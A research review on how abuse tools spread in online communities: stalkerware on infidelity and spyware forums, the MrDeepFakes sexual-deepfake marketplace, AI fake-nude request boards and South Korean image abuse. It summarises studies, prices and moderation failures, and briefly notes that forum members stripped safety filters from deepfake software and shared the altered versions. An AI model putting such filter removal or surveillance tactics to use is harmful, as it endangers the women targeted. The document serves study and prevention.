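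For now, 22.6 percent is the better estimate of how often a requester on a dedicated board gets a picture. The 0.4 percent figure mainly reflects how rarely people in the other thread answered in a way the software could recognize. The 84.1 percent figure is the most reliable as a record because the platform logged the outcomes, but it is weak evidence about abuse because only 323 of the 4,847 requests were for real people.

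### What public forums hide

People who succeed with a tool may have no reason to tell anyone. Hughes and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that if AI had brought cybercriminals large gains, someone would be selling guides, adaptations or services on the forums. That argument is reasonable for people who want money or status, but much weaker for a man who uses a chatbot to write to his former partner, because he has nothing to sell and good reason to keep quiet.

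Most researchers can't see private groups, and experienced members are probably the most likely to use them. Medeiros and colleagues attributed 8 percent of 4chan posts to veterans, but those posts contained a third of all mentions of one encrypted messaging app. Some veterans said they kept their more extreme images for private groups. A fall in public posts after a new law may therefore mean only that the most committed people have moved elsewhere.

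Posts also disappear, and many of the guides that Medeiros and colleagues examined were gone by the time they submitted their paper. Ghosh and colleagues could collect only requests still on public display, so they will have missed any that moderators had already removed, quite possibly the worst ones. The language model they used also would not process very explicit pictures, so they gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that the platform had rated as explicit. It would have missed any of these that identified the target only in a picture. They found 24 explicit requests for fakes of real people, and the true number is probably higher.

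Security companies can see some activity that doesn't appear on forums, including attacks by professional groups that never post in public. However, Hughes and colleagues note that these companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend, and they generally don't publish their data. A reported case proves that someone has used a tool in a certain way, but readers can't tell how common that use is without knowing how many cases the company examined and how it chose which to report.

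### Evidence from outside the forum

Prices are one independent check. Hughes and colleagues found a seller who charged $1 for a fake nude in 2023, and they suggest that changes in such prices could indicate how well safeguards work. But prices also depend on computing costs and competition, so sales figures help too. Prices should rise and sales fall if safeguards have made fakes harder to produce, while both should fall if fewer people want them. Published prices can also understate what people pay. Ghosh and colleagues calculated an average payment of $6.00 for sexual requests but treat it as a lower bound, because comments mentioned further payments outside the official system.

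Each referral link contains a code, so researchers can follow a promoter from one community to another. But link counts measure advertising, and only the operator knows how many people signed up. One Reddit post attracted 380 replies with referral links, some probably from automated accounts, and promoters also clicked one another's links to earn credits. Mentions of the most-promoted service fell sharply in October 2025, when it reserved the right to cancel those credits, but this doesn't show that fewer people were using it to make images.

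Download counts come closer to measuring use. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) analyzed the public records of image models adapted to depict real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that people had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. But one person may download dozens of files and never open most of them.

Of these checks, only victims' reports measure harm directly, but they come late and depend on where victims expect help. The University of Michigan School of Information describes an experiment in which researchers uploaded 50 AI-made nude images to X. The company removed them far faster after copyright complaints than after reports under its policy on non-consensual nudity. A well-advised victim might therefore file a copyright complaint, which a count of nudity reports alone would miss.

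### Collecting data and naming places

Researchers cannot realistically ask thousands of anonymous posters for consent. Hughes and colleagues rely on British Society of Criminology guidelines, which allow an exception for public communities when the research concerns collective behavior. The exception covers the posters, but the people in the pictures never chose to take part in the forum or the research. Medeiros and colleagues therefore analyzed only text. That protected the victims and the researchers, but made it harder to tell who was in a picture or whether it answered a request.

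Using outside companies to classify material creates another risk. Hughes and colleagues ran their language model on their own machines. Cui and colleagues used commercial services from Hive AI and Google to analyze images, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that they shared no data with external parties. Ghosh and colleagues sent material to OpenAI and acknowledge that this remains a concern. They also had only one person check the graphic content, accepting less reliable labels so that fewer people had to see it.

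Some forums charge for entry. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that its researchers paid a fee to observe a cybercrime forum. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) reports that its researchers paid some fees but turned down a forum that required $147 and 100 posts. The case for refusing is stronger in an abuse network, because the money could support the people who run it and the posts could add to the harm.

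*Entanglement* (2022), a study of an internet marketing forum, warns that published research on a community can wrongly label its ordinary members as criminals. Researchers commonly replace usernames and alter quotations, and Medeiros and colleagues checked that searching for their paraphrases did not lead to the original posts. They also reported the 4chan thread to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children because some posts referred to minors. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on a darknet forum, withheld its raw data but planned to share its overall findings with police and security contacts before publication.

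Naming a site can help regulators and victims act, but it can also send new users there. Hughes and colleagues named no forums. Cui and colleagues named the 4chan board because journalists and other researchers had already done so, but withheld the name of an archive of banned image models that they believed no earlier study had documented. That distinction is sensible because naming the archive would have told readers where to find the files, while naming a well-known board reveals little.

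## How spyware spread among people who monitor their partners

Spyware for watching a partner went on sale years before AI could make convincing fake images, so researchers have had longer to study how it spread. The typical product is a phone app that sends the phone user's location, messages, photos and calls to someone else. Companies openly sell many such apps to parents who want to track a child or employers who want to monitor staff, but the apps work just as well on the phone of an adult who has not agreed to be monitored. Security companies call apps that let one person secretly spy on another "stalkerware".

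### Respectable products

Chatterjee and colleagues published the first in-depth study of these tools, *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, in 2018. According to a University of Maryland summary, they collected apps from the web and from app stores and used machine learning to find several hundred that could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were "dual-use" apps, which have a legitimate purpose such as child safety or recovering a stolen phone.

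A legitimate purpose helps an app spread. A store cannot ban a parental monitoring app without taking it away from parents too, and *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) says these apps are so easy to get because they have legitimate uses. Buyers also don't have to admit to anyone, including themselves, that they are buying spyware. Nicola Dell, whose team at Cornell Tech ran a technology clinic for survivors of domestic abuse in New York, said that abusers very frequently used parental apps and ordinary location-sharing apps, sometimes with the victim's knowledge (Route Fifty, 2019).

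Spyware companies were often more open about spying on partners in their other marketing than in their product descriptions. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied this marketing and concluded that many companies were actively promoting their software for stalking. Most referred extensively to monitoring a spouse in their blogs and in text meant to raise their search ranking. One company hid such text in its web pages, where search engines would pick it up but visitors would not see it. Few companies bought many search ads, so banning such ads would have left most of this marketing in place.

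### Five forums

In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied what prospective customers told each other. They chose five public forums after searching the web much as a suspicious husband or wife might and following leads from earlier research. The forums held almost 20,000 threads and more than 200,000 posts, the oldest from 2005. Three were for people dealing with infidelity, and the other two were spyware forums on a mobile phone advice site. The researchers withheld the forums' names, partly to avoid advertising spyware.

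In the table, total views are the number of threads multiplied by the average views per thread. The researchers got the two percentages by reading 250 randomly chosen threads from each infidelity forum.

| Forum | Threads | Posts | Threads about surveilling a partner | Share of those that escalated | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for investigating a partner | 268 | 1,608 | 78% | 32% | 0.9 million |
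| Detecting infidelity | 1,175 | 8,932 | 51% | 38% | 5.7 million |
| Support after infidelity, on Reddit | 11,291 | 183,381 | 18% | 35% | Not available |
| Spyware for phones | 3,388 | 7,540 | Not studied | Not studied | 5.7 million |
| Spyware in general | 2,788 | 4,952 | Not studied | Not studied | 17.6 million |

The two spyware forums consisted almost entirely of advertising. On the one about phones, two accounts wrote 89 percent of the posts. One kept posting the same advertisement and the other replied with a word or two, apparently to make the forum more prominent in search results. Yet the two forums account for about 78 percent of the 30 million views that the researchers could count. Automated visits may have inflated that number, and a few threads probably attracted most of the traffic. Even so, many people who searched for spyware must have landed on a vendor's advertisement that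 looked like a conversation between users. In the terms of the Bass model, these posts were outside influence disguised as imitation, and an analyst who took them for word of mouth would overestimate how much people were learning from one another.

Tseng and colleagues therefore based their account of what people said on the three infidelity forums. They counted a thread as relevant if someone discussed using technology to track a partner or otherwise invade a partner's privacy. Three researchers sorted the 750 threads by hand and found 370 that qualified. Keywords would have been a poor substitute. On the forum about detecting infidelity, only 17 percent of threads contained any of five obvious words such as "spy" or "track", while the researchers judged three times that share relevant.

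Activity on the two specialized forums peaked between 2010 and 2015 and then dropped, while the Reddit community grew to an average of one new post every 15 minutes. Tseng and colleagues suspect a general move from niche sites to large platforms. If so, the discussion moved even though nobody had closed a forum, so a decline that follows an intervention may have another cause. They found little evidence that individuals carried methods from one forum to another. Only eight usernames appeared across forums that had no structural connection, although people can pick a new name.

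### Recommendations and repairs

Posters who asked for technical help mostly wanted to read a partner's past messages, follow the partner's activity in real time, or identify the person the partner might be seeing. Tseng and colleagues sort the advice these posters received into four categories: methods that need physical access to the partner's device, car or home; methods that work remotely, mainly through shared accounts and phone plans; ways to pressure or deceive a partner into giving access; and hiring private investigators. Much of this involves no spyware, so a study of spyware sales alone would have missed much of the surveillance.

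Members compared products, discussed whether the paid version was worth the money, and posted unprompted accounts of how they had monitored someone. These accounts worked as free advertising and could draw on a company's cover story. For example, members who recommended software that records a computer's screen often cited its use by employers as proof that it was legitimate.

Forum members also helped when something went wrong. A buyer who couldn't get an app to work, or whose partner had moved to a service the old method didn't cover, might well have given up, but strangers on these forums suggested alternatives or offered one-to-one support. This was probably the community's most important contribution to lasting adoption, because it kept people trying after a failure. It also saved vendors some of the cost of customer service.

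Some helpers were very skilled. A few described themselves as computer security professionals, and some offered other members tools they had built. Tseng and colleagues had not expected this, since earlier research with victims had described mostly simple methods. They call this exchange collaborative innovation and point out that the advice stays online for later readers, but they could not tell how many readers managed to use it.

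### How conversations escalated

In one thread, a newcomer asked for emotional support after an upsetting discovery about a relationship. An hour later someone replied with a list of ways to spy on the partner, and repeated the suggestions as the newcomer told more of the story. Tseng and colleagues use the term "escalation" for this pattern, in which someone makes a fairly harmless request and other members suggest ways to start surveillance or make it more severe.

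The pattern partly answers the objection that forums only attract people who have already decided to spy. This newcomer had not asked how to spy. Others were already spying when they arrived, most commonly by reading a partner's texts or emails, and the forum showed them how to go further. The researchers could see the advice but usually not what people did with it.

About a third of the relevant threads escalated on each of the three forums. Scaling the percentages in the table to each forum's full size gives about 70 escalating threads on the equipment forum, 230 on the detection forum and 700 on Reddit. The Reddit estimate is based on roughly 16 sampled threads and could be wrong by a third or more, but it would still be the largest. Most of these conversations therefore take place outside the equipment forum, where a moderator looking for places where people learn to spy on a partner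 would naturally start.

Tseng and colleagues found only a handful of threads in which members talked someone out of surveillance. These members argued that it would destroy the trust needed to repair the relationship, that it was unhealthy for the person doing it, or that it could lead to a criminal record or damage a divorce case. A few asked the poster to imagine how the partner would feel.

### Why posters thought it was deserved

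*So-called privacy breeds evil* (Bellini et al., 2021) analyzed 556 stories from public infidelity forums to study how people justified monitoring their partners. According to the University of Lausanne's *Interdependent Privacy and Surveillance in Intimate Relationships*, the writer had usually noticed a partner behaving differently, gathered evidence, and now wanted to know what to do next. The writers said they wanted to make sure the partner was faithful, prove a betrayal, or understand a sudden change. In most of the stories, the writer gave the partner's conduct as the reason for the surveillance, a justification close to Sykes and Matza's denial of the victim.

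Other members responded to the stories with sympathy and similar experiences of their own. They also told newcomers to share their story before asking for answers. Newcomers therefore justified themselves partly to get advice, which makes the stories less reliable as evidence of motive. Input's *Americans are obsessed with digitally stalking their loved ones* cites a survey by Norton, which sells security software, in which 44 percent of Americans who admitted monitoring a partner said they didn't trust them, and 38 percent said they were "just curious". Curiosity would be a weak justification on an infidelity forum, so posters there probably mention it less often than it motivates them.

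Bellini and colleagues arranged the stories into four stages, in which a person expects a partner to be completely open, changes attitude when the partner seems to fall short, escalates the surveillance, and finally may reflect on it. The sequence is not inevitable, and some people cut back because they felt reassured. Others cut back because they lacked the skill to go further, which supports the idea that easier tools lead to more surveillance. Only those who stopped seem to have reflected, and some of them then deleted what they had collected.

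Bellini told Input that posters often went from suspicion to planning very quickly, and that many would not want to admit such behavior to people they know. A forum could plausibly give them approval that is hard to get from friends. But they wrote their stories after they had started monitoring their partners, so the stories can't show whether the excuse or the monitoring came first.

### When the skill comes before the breakup

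In *Love Bytes Back*, Taylor, Talas and Hutchings looked for the same behavior in a large English-language hacking forum. They studied 29,666 posts from 2007 to 2022 that mention a breakup, a divorce or a former partner. Most of the posts had no clear motive. Of the 8,863 that did, software the researchers had trained labeled 72 percent as venting, 22 percent as spying and 4 percent as revenge.

The researchers expected many people to join the forum because of a breakup, but only 377 of the 13,586 users had made their first post about one. Nearly all the others were already members. Unlike people on the infidelity forums, who went looking for a technique because they had a grievance, these users had joined a community that valued technique before they had a grievance. Hobby forums for AI images could work the same way, so the members to worry about may have joined long before they had anyone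 in mind.

Taylor and colleagues also used software to classify 9,333 replies in threads that appeared to involve crime. It marked 491 as encouraging harm and 43 as discouraging it. These counts are rough, because at the 95 percent accuracy the researchers report, the software would mislabel about 450 replies, nearly as many as it marked as encouraging. The human annotators who prepared its training data also found it hard to distinguish encouragement from mere complicity. The researchers reviewed the 43 threads that contained discouragement, and it seemed to have little effect. Posters tended to ignore it, and some kept talking to more helpful members. The objections were often practical, such as that the plan would fail or was illegal, and someone who believes a hack is impossible may change their mind when a better tool appears.

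These figures can't be compared with the one-third rate on the infidelity forums because Tseng and colleagues counted threads, which one enthusiastic member can escalate, while Taylor and colleagues counted individual replies.

### Abusers who never needed to ask

People who already have a partner's phone or password have little reason to visit a forum. For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) held group discussions with 39 survivors in New York and interviewed 50 professionals who worked with survivors. Of these 89 people, 20 described abusers who had paid for the victim's devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared phone plan. The researchers call the typical attacker "UI-bound", meaning someone who logs in and uses the ordinary screens and buttons. All the survivors were women and nearly all had left the abuser,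 so the study covers male victims and people still in abusive relationships less well.

Sugiura and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain. Perpetrators often used spyware in simple ways, such as giving a device to a child, and a couple of cases in the press involved hired hackers. One man described by a support provider needed neither secrecy nor technical advice, because he persuaded his partner to accept a tracker so that he could come to her rescue.

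Forum posters are likely to be people who couldn't get into a partner's phone by simpler means, or who enjoy the technical side. Violent men who demand the password will be underrepresented. Some posters also ask for advice but never act on it. In the Norton survey, one in three Americans said they had read through a partner's phone, and one in ten said they had downloaded an app to monitor a partner. Those who downloaded an app could have found it through a search engine or a friend rather than a forum.

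Research with known abusers avoids some of this bias but has its own. A synthesis of seven research projects on 152 abusive partners found that they differed in how aware they were of their technology abuse, how deliberately they chose it and how able they were to stop. The researchers also consulted 20 people who run courses for abusive partners. These facilitators worried that discussing technology in a session would teach participants new techniques, a kind of learning that no public dataset would record.

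### Spyware in 2025 and 2026

One of the longest series of figures comes from the security company Kaspersky, which counts the customers on whose phones its software detects stalkerware. The number rose from 40,386 in 2018 to 67,500 in 2019, according to Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020). It then fell until 2022, and heise online's *Kaspersky report* gives 31,031 for 2023, about 6 percent more than the year before. For 2024 and 2025 together, Kaspersky (2026) reports just over 34,000. That averages just over 17,000 a year, a little more than half the 2023 figure, though the yearly numbers would be higher if many people were affected in both years.

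Kaspersky's figures do not establish that partner surveillance has halved. They depend on how many people use the company's products, and AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025) notes that Kaspersky's mobile app was not available on Google Play in September 2025. Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* says the count excludes monitoring apps that fall outside an agreed definition of stalkerware, so it may miss many of the dual-use apps that Chatterjee and colleagues found to be the majority. Developers are still making stalkerware, and Kaspersky identified 33 new families of it in 2024 and 2025.

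Counts of stalkerware depend partly on which security app is used to detect it. AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests security software, worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to test 13 Android security apps against 17 stalkerware apps. One product detected all of them, while the weakest blocked 53 percent, according to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025).

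The testers had found more stalkerware apps to include in 2020 and 2021. The Coalition Against Stalkerware suggests that regulators' attention may have reduced the supply, or that people who want to track a partner may have switched to Bluetooth trackers. A reduced supply would be good news, but a switch to trackers would mean that people were still tracking their partners by other means, and a count of apps cannot show which happened.

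Victim services are well placed to measure whether abusers are switching from apps to trackers, but their published figures are often too broad. The Next Web's *Domestic abusers are using easily accessible apps* cites a 2019 estimate by the British charity Refuge that about 95 percent of its cases involved technology-based abuse, which can mean a threatening text message as well as spyware. In a similarly broad survey in the 2026 Kaspersky report, 45.7 percent of respondents said they had experienced some form of technology-enabled abuse in the past year. Dell's clinic examined the problem more closely, but it saw only 44 survivors between November 2018 and May 2019. A clinic that checked every client's phone, accounts and belongings in the same way each year could show whether trackers were replacing apps, at least among people who seek help.

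### Predictions for later tools

If spyware stayed on sale because it was branded as dual-use, newer tools with an innocent purpose should stay available longer than openly abusive ones, and filters should miss them more often. Researchers could test this by comparing how long both kinds stay available in the same app store. If there is no difference, demand or weak enforcement is a better explanation than branding.

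Tools that require little skill should matter more than the most advanced techniques. Some members of infidelity forums could build their own tools, but survivors mostly described monitoring through passwords, shared accounts and ready-made apps. This fits the forecast, based on Rogers's criteria, that undressing services will spread quickly while few people train their own image models. Widespread use of methods that take days to learn would be evidence against that forecast.

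Partners had an advantage in using spyware because they had intimate access that few strangers had. A fake intimate image requires only a photograph, which a classmate or stranger can often get, so current and former partners should make up a smaller share of the people who make these images than of those who use spyware. Their share should be higher among people who use chatbots to impersonate a victim's friend, because private knowledge is useful again there.

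The role of moral justification is the hardest to predict. Posters who suspected infidelity had a justification that others would accept, but someone who makes sexual images of an actress can't claim that she betrayed them. If people need a justification before they adopt such a tool, communities that make these images would probably develop another one, perhaps that nobody is hurt, and newcomers would probably repeat it before they start. If people adopt the tools just as readily without a justification, then stories of infidelity may have mattered mainly because they helped posters get help on infidelity forums.

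## How sexual deepfake forums grew from 2017 to 2025

When sexual deepfakes first appeared, anyone could find photographs of a famous actress, but turning them into a convincing video was hard, so people who wanted to make one had good reason to ask strangers for help. Spyware, by contrast, took little skill but usually required access to a partner's phone or accounts.

In late 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" posted face-swapped videos to a community that had shared photoshopped sexual images of celebrities for years. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), fans of the videos then started their own community, r/deepfakes. Press coverage began in December. FakeApp came out in January 2018 and, according to the BBC's *Reddit bans deepfake porn videos*, let people run the process with a single button press. When Reddit banned r/deepfakes on February 7,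 2018, it was about two months old and had roughly 90,000 subscribers.

Some members had expected Reddit not to ban them because other companies hosted the videos. But Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had all banned such material in the previous week, and other members were already building replacements. The most important, MrDeepFakes, opened eight days after Reddit's ban and combined a video site with a forum.

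### Technical help on a pornography site

In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023), Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues compared archived posts from r/deepfakes with the text of the MrDeepFakes forum. The percentages in the table are shares of threads, except in the row on posters.

| | r/deepfakes | MrDeepFakes forum |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2017 to February 2018 | February 2018 to August 2021 |
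| Threads | 1,256 | About 5,200 |
| Technical questions and guides | 49.2% | 42.0% |
| Requests for fakes | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Finished fakes | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Face images, models and other files for making fakes | 3.2% | 20.5% |
| General discussion | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Posters with ten posts or fewer | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Paid requests per month | 7 | 70 (August 2021) |

Technical help was the largest category in both places. The share of threads offering files grew most. These files include prepared sets of face images, which save other users the work of assembling their own. The comparison is rough because a tenth of the Reddit threads could not be classified and an unknown number had disappeared before anyone archived them.

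The ban reduced forum discussion for years. From 2020 to August 2021, the new forum averaged about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of the total in r/deepfakes' busiest month. Some of the missing discussion probably moved to chat groups. Post counts are also a poor measure of the site's use, because most people visited to watch videos. Its audience grew rapidly after 2021.

Newcomers who asked for help on MrDeepFakes could expect an answer. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,256 question threads and found that 81 percent received a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. Accounts less than 45 days old had started 39 percent of these threads. The main guide to the most popular face-swapping program had 2 million views but only 855 replies, so most of the people who used it probably never posted.

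The forum had a lounge for introductions and off-topic talk, and members were generally polite to each other. Some offered private tutoring, partly to find customers. But fewer than 300 of the nearly 4,000 accounts in Timmerman and colleagues' data had written more than ten posts. Only this small group could have had the frequent, long-standing contacts that Sutherland considered most influential, unless members kept in touch through private messages.

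Members also warned each other about outsiders, gave advice on staying anonymous, and predicted that any group on a mainstream platform would get banned. When Timmerman and colleagues advertised paid interviews, their notice got more than 250 views, but only two people responded and one gave an interview.

Timmerman and colleagues partly blame the bans for leading people with respectable reasons to learn face-swapping to a pornography site. They argue that platforms removed technical discussion and pornography together, so both had to move elsewhere. This is only partly convincing, because r/deepfakes had already mixed the two and Reddit left several non-sexual deepfake communities open. Links from the software itself may have mattered more. Of 30 deepfake tutorials they sampled on YouTube, 17 linked to one of two related programs, and the download page for the main one linked to MrDeepFakes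 eight times. A student who only wanted to put a friend's face in a film scene could easily have reached the site this way.

### DeepNude

In June 2019, the app DeepNude briefly made much of this expertise unnecessary for still pictures. It turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes and cost $50, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. It had been on sale for a few months when press reports made it famous. The News Minute's *DeepNude app, which created fake nude pics of women, pulled down* dates the surge in interest to June 26, and the app soon began crashing. The makers had withdrawn it by June 28, according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). They said they had "greatly underestimated" demand and that misuse was too likely, but they expected copies to circulate anyway.

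In the Bass model's terms, DeepNude spread mainly through outside influence. Buyers didn't need anyone to teach them to use the app, and many must have heard of it from articles that condemned it. Press coverage had also helped r/deepfakes grow. One MrDeepFakes member credited the coverage with bringing in 100,000 people, and members of the forum debated whether to seek more. But coverage of DeepNude also led its makers to take it down, so it is hard to say whether the articles increased or reduced the number of people who used such tools.

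### Buyers and sellers

People who wanted video still had to learn face-swapping or pay someone to do it. Han and colleagues studied this trade by collecting public pages from MrDeepFakes in October and November 2023, without downloading any pictures or videos. The site then held 42,986 videos of about 3,800 named people, with more than 1.5 billion total views. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, about 95 percent were women, and most were actors or musicians.

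Timmerman and colleagues counted 142 men among the 455 people whose face images forum members had offered or discussed by 2021. Members may have used some of those images for jokes or film scenes, so a researcher who counted only the shared files would underestimate how heavily the sexual abuse fell on women.

By November 2023, MrDeepFakes members had posted 830 paid requests and 411 free ones. Nearly 95 percent of the paid requests got a reply, with a median wait of 16 hours, compared with 73 percent of the free requests, with a median wait of five days. A reply was often just an invitation to talk privately, so these rates are not directly comparable to the 4chan thread, where few requests got a useful reply. One seller had answered 531 requests. More than 90 percent of the 707 buyers made only one public request, perhaps because satisfied buyers went straight back to the same seller.

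About 228 people had responded to requests, and 55 of them had a "verified" badge. Applicants for the badge had to show that they made their own videos, have at least three on the site and have no warnings from moderators. Verified members could earn money through the site, and their uploads skipped moderation.

Most bargaining took place in private, and Han and colleagues found only 58 posts with usable prices. Sellers asked for $87.50 on average. The lowest offer was $1 for a one-minute video. The highest figure, $1,500, isn't really a deepfake price, because it was a moderator's estimate for hiring a special-effects professional to make by hand a scene that AI couldn't manage. Video length was only weakly correlated with price (0.29) and accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. Buyers said they would pay more for difficult camera angles, for several targets in one video, or for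 a male target, because material on men was scarcer.

The researchers also read a random sample of 263 paid requests to learn what buyers wanted. In nearly a quarter, the buyer expressed sexual pleasure or interest in the target. A few buyers wanted to humble or control her. In another 7 percent, buyers presented the request as a benefit to the community, and in ten requests they described the work as art or its makers as artists. Han and colleagues believe earlier research on online abuse had missed this wish to contribute as a motive.

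Buyers who can't pay much may also call the seller an artist and promise that the video will be popular just to persuade the seller to make it. One way to find out would be to check whether buyers shared the finished videos, as people who wanted to benefit the community should have done.

### Why so few people made the videos

A group of 657 users had uploaded more than 95 percent of the videos, an average of about 62 each. The site had about 611,000 forum profiles, though many must have been inactive.

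Making a face-swap took a lot of work. In early 2018 the usual recommendation was about 500 pictures of the target, and Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* put the time for one video at 8 to 12 hours. Standards then rose, and by 2023 forum members recommended 3,000 to 15,000 face images. It also required a powerful graphics card, which some members couldn't afford. Many used computing power online instead, often through a free Google service until Google banned deepfake training there in 2022. Half of all threads in the sections about sexual deepfake videos were about troubleshooting.

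The forum made it much easier to create fakes of some targets than of others. Members had started 711 threads to share ready-made sets of faces, and nearly all the sets were free. But of the 326 threads requesting a set for someone new, only 8 percent received a link to any files. Someone who wanted a fake of a colleague therefore usually had to gather and prepare the pictures themselves or pay an expert.

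From the beginning, people wanted fakes of those they knew personally. Vice reported that Reddit users shared fakes of girlfriends from high school. A user quoted in International Business Times' *Deepfakes* had many good photographs of an ex-girlfriend but no high-quality video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) described anonymous users targeting coworkers, classmates and friends, with a going rate of about $20 a fake.

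The difficulty of making deepfakes probably protected many private people in these years, but it can't be the whole reason celebrities dominated the site. A video of a famous singer can attract thousands of strangers, while a fake of a classmate mostly interests people who know her. Someone who made a fake of a classmate had little reason to upload it to an international website and good reason to keep it secret. The site's data cannot separate these two explanations.

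A small number of makers could still do widespread harm because the median video had 14,300 views. More than 40 percent of the named targets, about 1,500 people, appeared in only one video. A handful of actresses and pop stars would lead a ranking by number of videos, and the people who appeared only once would be hard to notice in it.

By 2023 sexual deepfakes were getting easier to make. Seventeen of the 141 software projects that members linked to needed little material, and the developers of some claimed that a single picture was enough. Several developers had added filters against sexual images, but skilled members removed them and shared the altered versions, so one expert could remove the obstacle for everyone else. These programs handled complicated scenes badly, and Han and colleagues describe a market that had split into quick, cheap fakes and expensive custom work. The cheap fakes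 were an early sign of a much larger shift toward targeting private individuals.

### Rules that moderators seldom enforced

MrDeepFakes permitted sexual deepfakes only of celebrities, which it defined partly by follower counts, such as at least 200,000 on TikTok or 100,000 on Instagram. Of the 1,942 targets that Han and colleagues looked up, 271 (14 percent) fell short of the threshold, including 29 for whom the researchers found no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had few followers or none. The real share of private people may be higher, because the researchers checked only the half of the targets who appeared in the most videos. It may also be lower, because some women may have deleted their accounts after finding themselves on the site.

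The rules also prohibited scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation, with a warning or a ban as the penalty, but a search for related words still found 1,017 videos. Another rule banned underage targets and referred to a list of people who had turned 18 too recently to be allowed. In August 2024 that list was empty. There was some support for an age limit, as members of r/deepfakes had worried about clips with the faces of under-16s shortly before Reddit's ban. On MrDeepFakes, however, a request that appeared to sexualize boys stayed online and received no public reply.

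Members who broke the rules often faced no visible consequences. In eight of the sampled requests, the buyer stated that the target was not a celebrity. One target was a girl the buyer liked, and another was the buyer's partner. Verified creators offered to help with both requests, and the second buyer later thanked a seller for delivering within a week from just a few photographs. No moderator objected, though a moderator did warn someone who asked for a fake of themselves that the creator might leak it.

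Han and colleagues found that 1,948 of the site's videos had become inaccessible. About three quarters of these carried a notice that the creator had requested deletion, so moderators could have removed at most about 485, or 1 percent of all the site's videos. Moderators may have blocked others before publication, because site administrators said they reviewed uploads by unverified users.

Sykes and Matza noticed that delinquents spare certain people. A rule protecting ordinary women may have let members think of themselves as decent, even though hardly anyone enforced it. The rule may also have been meant for outsiders, such as the companies that kept the site running.

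Members also had excuses for targeting the women whom the rules did not protect. In 148 discussion threads, Timmerman and colleagues found some people who thought making sexual fakes without consent was wrong and others who defended it. The defenders argued that a video is not violence, that deepfakes are a new art form, or that people had edited photographs this way for decades. Some said they would be flattered to appear in one. The claim that a video is not violence is an example of Sykes and Matza's denial of injury, and it may have served the same purpose as stories of infidelity on the spyware forums. However, general discussion made up less than 5 percent of threads, and, as on those forums, the excuse may have come after the act. The same people opposed using deepfakes for fraud, partly because they feared it would bring stricter laws.

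MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. According to its notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn service, and lost data made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not identify the provider. Only days earlier, the US Congress had passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, but no public evidence connects the two events. The wider activity outlasted the site, as the title of *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) indicates.

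### South Korea

In South Korea, people were sharing sexual images of women they knew long before AI could generate such images. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from the 1990s using 47 academic papers, 59 news articles and legal records. In an early case from 1997, high school students filmed themselves sexually assaulting a younger girl. Copies of the tape went around schools and then reached video shops, and people asked to buy it on the adult boards of early computer networks. The authorities arrested the victim, and she received probation for producing obscene material.

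As cameras got smaller, secret filming became common. The website Soranet, relaunched as a members' portal in 2003, gave full access only to people who submitted voyeuristic images, and members rose in rank by posting more severe ones. Some also used the site to invite others to assault women who were unconscious from drink. Regulators tried to block Soranet more than 200 times, but its operators kept changing the address and announcing the new one on social media. It closed in 2016 after a feminist campaign. Other companies made money from storing and distributing such footage. In 2018, police found that many of the firms that filtered the footage, or that victims asked to remove it, had hidden links to the platforms hosting it.

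The abuse then moved to Telegram, a messaging app. In 2019 the public learned of the "Nth rooms", chat rooms whose operators had extorted women into producing degrading sexual material. In 2024 journalists reported on Telegram rooms where people from the same school or institution collected photographs of their peers and turned them into sexual deepfakes. The victims came from more than 500 schools and included pupils and teachers. Koreans already had a word for this kind of abuse, which translates as "peer humiliation".

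Cha and colleagues attribute the continuity to misogyny, male communities that reward participation, and a weak response from police and courts. Their sources are suited to a history of practices and laws but don't track individuals from one platform to another. Cha and colleagues therefore can't show whether former Soranet users taught people on Telegram or a new generation developed similar methods independently.

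Soranet and MrDeepFakes both gave members status for their contributions, and most of their targets were women. Soranet required people to take part in abuse to become full members, which also gave members a reason not to report one another. MrDeepFakes let anyone watch and asked for proof of skill only from those who wanted a badge.

Deepfake communities in more than one country have moved after losing a platform. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes communities that have moved among Reddit, 4chan, Telegram, Discord and elsewhere, and calls them an "entry point" where newcomers learn from experienced users.

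The focus on celebrities looks more like a product of face-swapping technology. Face-swapping took a great deal of skill, and its best-known products showed people whose pictures were plentiful. Koreans used hidden cameras, which take little skill, against women around them. Koreans made up 11 percent of the most frequent targets on MrDeepFakes, many of them pop singers, while members of the Telegram rooms targeted schoolmates. So the kind of target depended on the tool and the place, even among victims from one country. This is only suggestive, because nobody knows how many of the people who made the pop-star videos were Korean.

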